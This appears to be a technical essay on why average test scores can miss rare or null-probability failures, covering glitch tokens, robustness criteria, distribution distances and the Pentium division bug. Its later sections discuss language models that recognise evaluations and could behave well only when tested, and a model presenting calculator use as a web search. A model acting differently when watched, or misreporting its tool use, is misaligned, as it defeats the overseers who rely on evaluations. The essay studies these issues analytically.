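Severely under-trained tokens hardly ever occur in the training text. Most benchmark prompts are made of similar text, so a random prompt is unlikely to include the tokens the model was trained on least. Liu and colleagues searched a sample of 364 million tokens from OLMoE's training data for the model's 251 near-zero tokens and found none. If we treat the positions as independent draws, the $3/n$ bound puts the combined frequency of all 251 below about 8 in a billion. A benchmark with a million tokens of similar text would then have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Tokens in real text come in clusters, so the true uncertainty is larger.

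Sampling uniformly from the vocabulary would find such tokens quickly. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, or 0.43% of its vocabulary. A prompt of 100 tokens drawn this way and fed directly to the model would contain at least one of the 556 about 35% of the time. The same failure set therefore has substantial probability under the uniform distribution over token sequences, but very little under ordinary English text. But most of these random prompts would be gibberish, so it would be hard to define a wrong answer.

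The frequency of a failure can also change completely when the text is in another language. Liu and colleagues found near-zero tokens that ordinary text can produce in 67 of 291 open model repositories, including fragments of Telugu and Basque words. When they trained one of these models, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, further on Telugu text, the near-zero vectors caused corrections so large that their squares exceeded the largest 32-bit floating-point number and became infinite. The training software then divided the whole update by infinity, which gives zero, and continued without an error message. This happened in about 20% of the training steps.

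Testing the vocabulary one entry at a time still misses failures that need a combination of tokens, such as particular numbers in an arithmetic problem. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 gave very strange responses to the prompt "see the below" followed by a dash on a new line. According to the post, the model treated the prompt as unfinished text, continued it, and then attributed the continuation to the user. Variants such as "see the story below" had a similar effect. The words are common, so a scan for rare tokens would not flag them, and a benchmark of complete questions would be unlikely to include a message that breaks off before its content.

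## Average, almost-every-input and worst-case scores

For the same model, inputs and loss function, an evaluator can compute several scores, including the mean loss, a high quantile of the loss and the maximum loss. The choice of score determines how small a set of failures can be and still change the result.

The scores are easy to compare on a toy model whose input is a number drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. The model's loss is 1 on the interval from 0.2 to 0.201, which has probability 0.001, and 100 at the single point 0.5. Its loss is 0 everywhere else.

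### Six scores for one loss function

Let $X$ be a random input and $\ell(X) \ge 0$ its loss.

- The mean is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(X)]$.
- The $L^q$ norm is $\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell(X)^q]\big)^{1/q}$. With $q = 1$ it equals the mean, and a higher $q$ gives more weight to large losses.
- The $\rho$-essential supremum is the smallest $u$ for which $\Pr[\ell(X) > u] \le \rho$. With $\rho = 1\%$ it is the 99th percentile of the loss. In finance its name is value at risk.
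- The conditional value at risk is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of inputs.
- The essential supremum is the smallest $u$ for which $\Pr[\ell(X) > u] = 0$.
- The supremum is the smallest $u$ that no input's loss exceeds.

The table gives each score for the toy model and for two partly repaired versions of it.

| Score | Interval and point fail | Only the interval fails | Only the point fails |
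|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| $L^2$ norm | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0 |
| $L^{10}$ norm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $L^{100}$ norm | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| $\rho$-essential supremum, $\rho = 1\%$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, $\rho = 1\%$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $\rho$-essential supremum, $\rho = 0.05\%$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Essential supremum | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Supremum | 100 | 1 | 100 |

When a developer repairs the point, only the supremum changes. In the $L^q$ norm, the interval contributes $0.001 \times 1^q$ and the point contributes $0 \times 100^q$, so the norm is $0.001^{1/q}$, which approaches 1 rather than 100 as $q$ grows.

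The scores have no fixed order from lenient to strict. The $L^q$ norms and the conditional value at risk always lie between the mean and the essential supremum, but a quantile can be lower than the mean, as the 99th percentile is here. A quantile can also change abruptly with its level. The toy model's $\rho$-essential supremum is 1 when $\rho$ is below 0.1% and 0 otherwise.

### Essential supremum and supremum

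Researchers often call the essential supremum the worst case, although it ignores the loss on any null set. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) discuss two training methods meant to interpolate between average and worst-case loss, one using $L^q$ norms and the other a soft maximum, $\frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{t\ell(X)}]$. They point out that both approach the essential supremum as $q$ or $t$ grows, and that the essential supremum corresponds to a weaker adversary than the supremum.

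The worst-case score and the essential supremum agree if the loss is continuous and we consider only inputs in the support of the distribution. If the loss exceeds $c$ at some input in the support, it also exceeds $c$ on a neighbourhood of that input, which has positive probability, so the essential supremum is at least $c$. Conversely, the support has probability one, so the essential supremum can't exceed the largest loss on it.

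The toy model's loss jumps at 0.5, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The argument also doesn't apply to inputs outside the support, no matter how smooth the loss is. If the deployment distribution has a point mass at 0.5, the essential supremum under that distribution is 100.

The largest loss on a benchmark is the essential supremum of the loss under the empirical distribution $P_n$. As the number of random draws from $P$ grows, it approaches the essential supremum under $P$ from below. A thousand draws miss the toy model's bad interval with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, and then the largest observed loss is 0. The sample also gives no upper limit on the essential supremum, since the loss could be a million on a small interval that no draw hit.

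An evaluator can compute an upper limit for a quantile such as the $\rho$-essential supremum. Each draw has a probability of at least $\rho$ of producing a loss at least as large as the $\rho$-essential supremum, so the zero-failure bound applies. After 2,995 independent draws, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the $\rho$-essential supremum for $\rho = 0.1\%$ is no higher than the largest loss observed. This holds for every distribution and every loss function, but it does not limit the loss on the worst 0.1% of inputs.

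### What accuracy at every input costs

To limit the loss at inputs between the samples, we have to assume something about the function there. *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves that knowing the function is a ReLU network of a certain size helps very little.

In their setting, an algorithm has to reconstruct an unknown ReLU network from its exact outputs at $m$ points. The algorithm may choose each point after seeing the earlier outputs, and it may use randomness and unlimited computing time. The network has $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, $L$ layers with up to $3d$ neurons each, and coefficients between $-c$ and $c$. If the algorithm can reconstruct every such network with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, then

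$$m \ge \left(\frac{c^L\,(3d)^{L-2}}{512\,\varepsilon}\right)^{d}.$$

The paper defines the error as an essential supremum, which equals the supremum here if the reconstruction is also continuous. For high accuracy, the lower bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with both the input dimension and the depth. In the paper's example, with $d = 15$, $c = 2$, $L = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 1/1024$, the number of samples has to exceed the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The formula gives about $10^{160}$ samples for a network with only about 11,000 parameters.

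An error of 1/1024 is a strict requirement for these networks, because their largest possible output is about $10^{13}$. If the permitted error were one million, less than a ten-millionth of that output, the bound would still require about $10^{25}$ samples. Once the permitted error passes about 46 million, the bound no longer requires even one sample.

The proof uses networks that compute a narrow bump, like the earlier tent function but in $d$ dimensions. Each bump is zero outside one small cell of the input cube. If we divide the cube into more than $m$ cells, at least one contains no sample. A network with its bump in that cell returns 0 at every sampled point, so the algorithm can't distinguish it from a network that always returns 0. Its output is therefore wrong by at least half the bump's height for one of the two networks. With more samples, the bump must fit in a smaller cell, which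 limits its height, but the cells shrink slowly in high dimensions. Halving the width of every cell in 15 dimensions takes $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ times as many cells. For randomised algorithms, Berner and colleagues arrange the bumps in a grid and show that any $m$ points miss at least half of them.

For the mean-square error, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with $d$. A missed bump fills a tiny volume, so it adds little to an average. Finding the network that best fits those samples may still be computationally infeasible.

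Berner and colleagues also show that the dependence on $\varepsilon$ is tight. An algorithm that samples the network on a grid and uses the value at the nearest grid point reaches error $\varepsilon$ with at most $(C/\varepsilon)^d$ samples, where $C$ depends on the network's design. This works because bounded coefficients limit how quickly the network's output can change.

In one experiment, they used ordinary training to fit a network to 1,000 random samples of the one-dimensional function $\log(\sin(50x) + 2) + \sin(5x)$. Its mean absolute error was 0.0028 and its maximum error was 0.19, about 68 times larger. By Markov's inequality, a mean of 0.0028 allows an error of 0.19 or more on at most 1.5% of inputs, but we can't tell from the mean which inputs those are.

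In a larger set of experiments, networks learned to imitate 40 other networks with random coefficients, using between 100 and 100,000 samples. With one input dimension, the maximum error seemed to stop falling as the number of samples increased. In one case with 100 samples, the maximum error was about eleven times the mean error, because the network being imitated had spikes between the samples. These experiments used only one and three input dimensions, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't confirm exponential growth.

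### Functions that escape the bound

The theorem concerns the hardest network in a class, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical networks are as hard. They also give examples of functions for which accuracy everywhere is feasible. A polynomial in one variable with degree below $m$ is determined by its values at $m$ points. Similar results hold for polynomials in many variables with few non-zero terms, and for certain spaces of smooth functions defined by kernels. A developer who knows that the target is close to a polynomial can fit the polynomial first and then build a network that computes it, although this is very different from how developers normally train networks.

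Later work extends the bound to other settings. *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* (Abdeljawad and Grohs, 2023) proves a similar result for networks that use the square of ReLU. The guaranteed error falls no faster than about $m^{-8/d}$, however well such networks can approximate the target. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) considers functions that ReLU networks can approximate closely but may not represent exactly. It shows that the guaranteed $L^p$ error falls no faster than about $m^{-(1/p + 1/d)}$, so the dimension matters most when $p$ is large. The paper also covers operators, which turn one function into another, such as today's temperature map into tomorrow's. For these, no algorithm can guarantee that the maximum error falls as any fixed power of $1/m$.

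For networks built from the smooth function tanh, by contrast, Grohs and Trödler (2026) show in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* that if the design is fixed and has $P$ parameters, exact outputs at almost any $2P + 1$ points determine the output everywhere. For a tanh network with the same design as in the example above, 22,233 points are enough. The bump argument fails because tanh networks are analytic, so a network that is exactly zero outside a small cell must also be zero inside it.

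Their result also bounds the maximum difference between two networks $u$ and $v$ by their differences at the sampled points:

$$\sup_x |u(x) - v(x)| \le \frac{1}{\delta}\,\max_i |u(x_i) - v(x_i)|.$$

This holds on a bounded region of inputs for networks whose parameters stay within a closed, bounded set that excludes degenerate cases, such as two identical neurons in a layer. The theorem guarantees that $\delta$ is positive, but it may be too small to be useful. If $\delta$ were $10^{-12}$, rounding errors of $10^{-7}$ in the outputs would allow a difference of 100,000 elsewhere.

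Finite precision brings the difficulty back. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (2026), the pair's earlier paper, constructs tanh bumps that are almost zero outside a small region, so rounding can hide them. Under its assumptions, the guaranteed $L^p$ error falls no faster than $m^{-1/p}$, where $m$ is the number of samples, until $m$ reaches a threshold that can grow exponentially with depth. Computers round their outputs, so the result for exact values may offer little protection in practice.

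### The case for leaving out a small fraction

Robey and colleagues propose requiring image classifiers to be accurate at nearly every input instead of every input. They argue that adversarial training, in which a model learns from the most damaging small changes that an attack can find, is too conservative. It reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and for some problems it needs far more data. They attribute a disproportionate share of these drawbacks to a few rare events. They compare their proposal to control theory, where engineers often design systems to meet a constraint with high probability instead of with certainty.

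Their criterion, probabilistic robustness, uses a distribution of random changes $\delta$ to each input, usually uniform within a fixed distance. For a classifier $h$, an input $x$ and its right label $y$, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\rho\text{-}\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{\delta}\ \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

With 0-1 loss, an input counts as a failure if more than a fraction $\rho$ of its random changes lead to a wrong answer.

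The score takes a quantile over the changes and then a mean over the inputs. In the toy model, with changes of up to 0.01 in either direction, the score is 0 for $\rho = 5\%$, because the bad interval never fills more than 5% of an input's neighbourhood. It is 0.0206 for $\rho = 1\%$, and 0.021 if we replace the quantile with the essential supremum. If we use the supremum over the changes, as adversarial training aims to do, the score is 2.021, because 2% of all inputs are within 0.01 of the isolated failure at 0.5 and each of them gets a loss of 100. A worst-case search around each test input can therefore give weight to a null set, provided that it finds the failure.

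Robey and colleagues prove that their criterion can reduce accuracy only slightly in high dimensions. They study the best linear classifier for two classes of normally distributed inputs, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The gap between the best achievable probabilistic robustness and the ordinary error rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the dimension $d$ grows, for any fixed $\rho > 0$, but does not shrink at $\rho = 0$.

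Suppose the classes are equally common, the centres are at distance 2 from the boundary, the standard deviation is 1 and changes to an input can have length up to 1. The best classifier misclassifies 2.3% of unchanged inputs. In 3,072 dimensions, 2.5% of inputs fail the probabilistic criterion with $\rho = 1\%$, but an attacker can cause an error on 15.9%.

They also construct learning problems for which adversarial robustness needs a number of samples proportional to $\log(1/\rho_0)$, while probabilistic robustness with $\rho \ge \rho_0$ needs only a constant number. Other problems may not offer this saving.

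Quantiles are hard to optimise directly, so their training method minimises the conditional value at risk, which is never lower than the quantile. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and estimated each image's failure probability from 100 random changes.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images right on at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under attack |
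|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The method beat every alternative by more than five percentage points under random changes and lost very little accuracy on unaltered images. But it did no better than ordinary training under attack.

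### Problems with the definition

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, found that the probabilistic criterion can give zero loss to an image that the model misclassifies, as long as the model is right on most of the images nearby. If the changes have a smooth distribution, the unaltered image has probability zero among its neighbours, so its own loss doesn't count. They repair the criterion by using the larger of the loss on the unaltered image and the $\rho$-essential supremum of the loss over its neighbours.

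They also examine whether these methods interpolate between ordinary and adversarial training. With the repair and the conditional value at risk, the lowest achievable loss approaches that of adversarial training as $\rho$ goes to 0. The best classifiers are guaranteed to approach those of adversarial training only if every set with zero probability under the random changes also has zero probability under the data. A finite training set with uniform random changes violates this condition, because the training images are point masses.

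*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods across 229 models and concluded that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. It suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But *PRBench* measures probabilistic robustness only on images that the model classifies correctly before any change. It found that the code of Robey and colleagues counts all images. The choice of which images to count affects how the methods rank. The table gives the *PRBench* CIFAR-10 results for one type of network, and its fourth column is the product of the second and third.

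| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Right on 99% of random changes, share of correct images | Same, share of all images | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0.00% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0.02% |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 49.18% |

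Adversarial training has the best probabilistic robustness score when only correctly classified images are counted, but the worst when all images are counted. Simple training on random noise scores best on all images. The claim that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness as a by-product therefore holds only if we exclude the images it misclassifies to begin with.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object to the tolerance $\rho$ because someone has to justify its value and results with different values are hard to compare. They also criticise estimates from only 100 random changes. An image that fails on 2% of changes should not pass at $\rho = 1\%$, but it has about a 40% chance of passing because it fails on at most one of the 100 changes sampled. They propose "tower robustness", the probability that the model is right on a random neighbour of a random input.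 This removes the tolerance, but the score is still an average, taken over a slightly blurred version of the data, so an isolated failure has no effect on it.

### What an attacker does with the remaining 1%

The main objection to probabilistic robustness is that an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. If 1% of the changes to an image cause an error, an attacker who can search will pick one of them every time. Robey and colleagues' results support this. Their CIFAR-10 model was right on at least 99% of random changes for 88.55% of images, but it classified only 0.71% of images correctly under an attack within the same limits.

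By the earlier calculation for a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, keeping errors at least half the permitted distance away would require a $\rho$ below $10^{-190}$, which is too small to check by sampling. Still, in Robey and colleagues' experiments, a smaller $\rho$ improved accuracy under attack, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Their training method uses the average of the worst losses, so it can respond to rare errors that the quantile leaves out.

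Supporters of probabilistic robustness can answer that many applications face random disturbances instead of attackers, and Zhang and colleagues note that these applications often need only to keep the risk below an acceptable level. A camera on a factory line, for example, may have sensor noise but nobody trying to fool it. The criterion is reasonable there if the noise in the test resembles the real noise. But attackers have a reason to look for the remaining 1% in a spam filter or a face-recognition lock.

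Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy because, as Mu and Lim point out, an attack can fail even when a damaging change exists. A better attack could therefore lower the 50.02% measured for the best adversarially trained model in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

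## When real use lands on the failure set

Whether a null failure matters depends on the deployment distribution $Q$. If $Q$ is smooth, a failure set of zero volume has probability zero in use, as it does in testing. A sensor that reads a fluctuating voltage comes close to this case, because nobody picks the voltage and nothing holds it at exactly 0.5.

On a computer that probability is tiny instead of zero, so the cost of a failure matters. If a program draws one of $2^{53}$ evenly spaced values a million times a day, it draws 0.5 about once in 25 million years. At a billion dollars per failure, the expected cost is about 40 dollars a year. Developers can therefore ignore a null failure if deployment inputs come from a smooth distribution, nobody chooses them and no single failure is very costly, but many products violate at least one of these conditions.

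### Inputs that recur exactly

Inputs to software often repeat exactly. A form sends its default value, a blank field arrives as an empty string, a missing reading becomes zero, and people paste the same template into a chatbot. Each of these repeated inputs puts a point mass in $Q$.

Chat logs contain some large point masses. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) examined 777,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log, and found the exact prompt "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt" almost 1,000 times, or in roughly one conversation in 800. Because the paper was about prompts that people type themselves, it discarded opening messages that occurred more than three times, along with those that shared their first or last 25 characters, leaving only 295,000 conversations. That was sensible for its purpose, but a benchmark drawn from the cleaned log would give the dot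 prompt probability zero.

Prompts also recur over time. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, divided public chat logs into files for exploration and files for later checks. Of the harassment requests in the later files, 61% repeated a prompt from the earlier ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found many exact repeats within and across months on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and warned that developers could overfit to them. Testers can use old logs to predict which inputs will come back.

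### People who choose their inputs

Someone who knows a failing input $x$ can send it every time, and the deployment distribution is then $\delta_x$. The average loss under $\delta_x$ is just $\ell(x)$, and no average can exceed the largest loss, so

$$\sup_x \ell(x) = \sup_x \int \ell\, d\delta_x = \sup_Q \int \ell\, dQ.$$

The worst-case loss is therefore the largest average loss over all point-mass distributions, and an attacker gains nothing by mixing several inputs. If the attacker could use only distributions with a density relative to $P$, the largest average loss would be the essential supremum, which ignores failures on sets of probability zero under $P$.

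People can choose failing inputs without malice. Glitch tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" hardly ever occur in ordinary text, but curious people who hear about them type them in.

### A failing input with weight $w$

Suppose the test distribution $P$ is smooth, the model fails only at $x_0$, and deployment follows the mixture

$$Q = (1-w)P + w\,\delta_{x_0}.$$

The failure rate is 0 under $P$ and $w$ under $Q$. With $w = 0.0001$ and a million uses a day, the model fails about 100 times a day. The first failure comes after 10,000 uses on average, which takes less than 15 minutes. The chance of a whole day without a failure is below $10^{-43}$.

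Draws from $Q$ would expose the problem quickly, since 30,000 draws include $x_0$ with 95% probability. A tester with a log of real inputs can spot $x_0$ before running the model, because it occurs about 100 times in a million entries, while no value drawn from a smooth distribution occurs twice.

Whether a failure rate of 0.01% is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. If each success is worth one cent, the product does more harm than good once a failure costs more than about 100 dollars. This calculation assumes that many small gains can make up for one large loss. Most people would reject that assumption if the failure kills someone or causes irreversible damage, and then a good average doesn't make the rate acceptable, even when the tester has computed it under $Q$.

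### What can carry a test score to deployment

Using a test score to forecast performance in deployment assumes that $P$ and $Q$ are close in some sense. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, review ten measures of distance between distributions and show that the choice among them can change the conclusion. For a failure at a single point, the choice of measure determines whether closeness between $P$ and $Q$ guarantees anything about deployment.

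If the density ratio is capped, as in the discussion of finite inputs, the deployed failure rate is at most a fixed multiple of the tested rate. The mixture has no finite cap, however small $w$ is, because $P$ gives $x_0$ probability zero.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The failure set is one of these sets, so the failure rates differ by at most $d_{TV}$. For the mixture, the distance is exactly $w$, which equals the true failure rate of 0.01%. The guarantee weakens when losses can be large. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) uses a distribution that gives the number $n$ probability $1/n$ and puts the rest on 0. As $n$ grows, its total variation distance from the point mass at 0 goes to 0. But if the loss equals the input, the average loss is 1 for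 every $n$, compared with 0 under the point mass.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \int \log\frac{dQ}{dP}\, dQ.$$

By convention, $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is infinite if $Q$ puts mass where $P$ has none, so it is infinite for the mixture even when $w$ is $10^{-100}$. In contrast, $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is only $-\ln(1-w)$, or about 0.0001 when $w = 0.0001$. Pinsker's inequality, $d_{TV} \le \sqrt{D/2}$, then gives an upper bound of 0.71% on the deployed failure rate, which is correct but about 70 times the actual rate. A claim that "the KL divergence is small" therefore means little unless it states the direction.

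The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, the average losses under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $L$ times this distance. With uniform $P$ and $x_0 = 0.5$, a 0.0001 share of the probability moves by an average of 0.25, so the distance is 0.000025.

A pass/fail loss jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no Lipschitz constant, and a small Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee a small change in failure rate. Suppose the test inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and users enter similar numbers rounded to three decimals. Rounding moves each number by only 0.00025 on average, but a model that fails on exactly the three-decimal numbers goes from a failure rate of 0% to 100%. The total variation distance here is 1. As *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*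 (2025) notes, total variation equals Wasserstein distance when every move counts as 1, however short. Total variation therefore suits a loss that can change completely between neighbouring inputs.

| Measure | Value for the mixture | Bound on the deployed failure rate | When there is no useful bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the density ratio | No finite cap | None | $Q$ has mass where $P$ has none |
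| Total variation | 0.0001 | 0.01% | The distance is 1, or losses have no ceiling |
| KL divergence, averaged over $Q$ | Infinite | None | $Q$ has mass where $P$ has none |
| KL divergence, averaged over $P$ | 0.0001 | 0.71% | The divergence is 2 or more (with Pinsker's inequality) |
| Wasserstein | 0.000025 | None | The loss has jumps |

All of these distances depend on $Q$, so the tester can't determine them from test results alone and needs data from deployment or an assumption about it.

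### The Pentium division bug

In late 1994, Intel and IBM both published estimates of how often a particular error in one chip would occur. Their estimates differed by a factor of several hundred thousand.

The chip was Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993. It divided in base 4 and looked up each digit of the answer in a table with 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. Intel blamed a faulty script for the omission. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the transistors on the chip, instead traces the omission to a mathematical mistake that left out 16 entries, 11 of them harmless.

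A division reached a bad entry only if the divisor began with one of five bit patterns followed by a long run of ones, and the numerator also had a suitable value. These divisors lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or just below one of those numbers scaled by a power of two. Dividing by 3 itself is safe, but a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 gets a result very slightly below 3, because it can't store either decimal exactly.

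Intel's estimate appeared in a white paper. Sharangpani and Barton (1994), in *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*, took all bit patterns to be equally likely and arrived at one error in nine billion divisions. More than a trillion test divisions agreed with this figure, according to Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, an article in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*. Intel assumed that a spreadsheet user performs 1,000 divisions a day, and announced one error in 27,000 years. (The rounded inputs give about 25,000.)

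Twelve days after the white paper, IBM Research (1994) rejected the assumption that all bit patterns are equally likely. It simulated sums and differences of ten random amounts below ten dollars, such as 4.57, and counted results with one of the bad patterns followed by 32 ones. Under that assumption, about one divisor in 13 billion would have this form. In the simulation, 188 out of 100,000 did. IBM settled on one risky divisor in 1,000 and one matching numerator in 100,000, which gives one error in 100 million divisions. It assumed 4.2 million divisions a day, so its typical user would get an error every 24 days.

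The choice of operands accounts for a factor of 90 in the gap between these headline figures, and the number of divisions per day accounts for a factor of 4,200. An error would occur about every six years with Intel's operands and IBM's workload, and about every 270 years with IBM's operands and Intel's workload.

Gwennap found IBM's workload absurd because a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates, and repeating a division adds no new chance of an error. He also thought IBM had ignored how many operands are whole numbers, and called its rate of one in 100 million a likely extreme upper bound. He argued that if errors were as common as IBM claimed, many more users would have noticed them. IBM also sold a competing processor. These are good reasons to doubt the 24-day figure, but they don't justify the uniform assumption.

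In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) tried several kinds of operands. In one experiment, he started with 1 and repeatedly added, subtracted, multiplied and divided the results at random. The chip made 12 errors in 50 million divisions. In another, he divided pairs of "bruised integers", his name for whole numbers from 1 to 100 with a millionth subtracted from each. For 4.999999/14.999999, the chip returned 0.333329 instead of 0.33333329. The table lists these results beside the estimates from Intel, IBM and Tim Coe, an engineer who worked out the chip's division method from its errors.

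| Operands | Errors per division | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random bits, single precision | 1 in 40 billion | Pratt |
| Random bits, double precision | 1 in 9 billion | Intel |
| Results of simple decimal arithmetic | 1 in 100 million | IBM |
| Results of random arithmetic starting from 1 | 1 in 4 million | Pratt |
| Divisors just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | Coe |
| Bruised integers up to 100 | 1 in 400, counting only relative errors of at least a millionth | Pratt |

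The error rate varies by a factor of 100 million across the rows, although the chip is the same in each. In Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Pratt attributed the disagreement to the difference between random data and random programs. Programs produce numbers near whole numbers far more often than random bits do, and the failures are concentrated near whole numbers.

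Random testing could find this bug. Pratt put the rate for random double-precision operands at one error per 75 minutes of continuous division, and Intel's tests had found the problem by mid-1994, months before the public heard of it. The mistake was using the uniform failure rate to make a claim about users. A bound based on Intel's rate would need a density-ratio cap of at least 22 million to cover someone who divides bruised integers.

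Publicity then created a point mass at one failing division, $4195835/3145727$. Coe had found that it produces one of the largest errors, and Gwennap printed a spreadsheet formula based on it so that readers could test their own machines. Every owner who tried the formula on a faulty chip entered exactly this pair, which two random double-precision numbers will practically never form.

Gwennap expected the replacement programme to cost Intel less than $10 million. After IBM suspended its Pentium sales, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, which cost $475 million. The white paper's error rate may well have been about right for users who rarely divide, but it did not indicate what the bug would cost.

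### When a model can tell a test from real use

Total variation also measures how easily an observer can tell two distributions apart. Suppose we draw one input, with equal chance, from either $P$ or $Q$ and ask someone to guess which. The best possible guesser is right with probability

$$\frac{1 + d_{TV}(P,Q)}{2}.$$

Perfect guessing requires a distance of 1. $P$ and $Q$ are then mutually singular, and the set of inputs that the guesser labels "test" separates them. If the guesser is the model itself, it could behave well on those inputs and badly on all others, so its failure rate would be 0% in testing and 100% in deployment.

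Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model scored highest.

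These scores imply a minimum distance. A detector's hit rate can't exceed its false-alarm rate by more than $d_{TV}$, and it follows that a score of $A$ requires

$$d_{TV} \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1-A)}.$$

This gives a total variation distance of at least 0.31 for the weakest models and 0.53 for the strongest, if the scores hold beyond the sample. Distances that large allow a deployed failure rate 31 or 53 percentage points above the tested one. The real records came from public sources, so the distance from any company's traffic may be different. Asking the question may also make a model suspect tests it otherwise wouldn't, and the method assumes that models answer honestly.

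Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found a sharper separation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had a model classify conversations from six groups of standard tests and from real ChatGPT traffic as tests or real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of each test group as tests, but only about 5% of the real traffic, so the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.93. The model relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users informally trying out ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork, so the two overlap a little.

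A model that recognises a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested, and may not behave differently if it does. In the same study, the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 27% of tests for scheming, 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks and 0.018% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

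### Testing on yesterday's traffic

Williams and colleagues ran that comparison as part of a larger project to bring the test distribution closer to $Q$. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) announced the method. The developers take a random sample of real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for misbehaviour. Because the sample is random, a prompt that makes up 0.01% of the traffic, like the point mass in the mixture, would appear about ten times in 100,000 sampled conversations.

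The simulated conversations also looked real. The detector labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of actual traffic.

To check the forecasts, Williams and colleagues compared predicted and actual rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several releases. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. In the 13 cases where an actual rate changed by at least half and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also gave a prediction, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. But for the latest model, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

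The worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. If we count tool responses as part of a model's input, these differences are another gap between $P$ and $Q$, which even a perfect sample of user messages wouldn't close.

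The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests sent through OpenAI's API. Programs send many of the API requests, so these probably contain more fixed templates and default values than ordinary chat does. And old traffic can't include a prompt that becomes popular after the release.

Even when the test distribution matches real use, an evaluation can miss rare failures. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) cite this limitation as a reason to use special methods for estimating how often rare events occur.

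### When averages are enough

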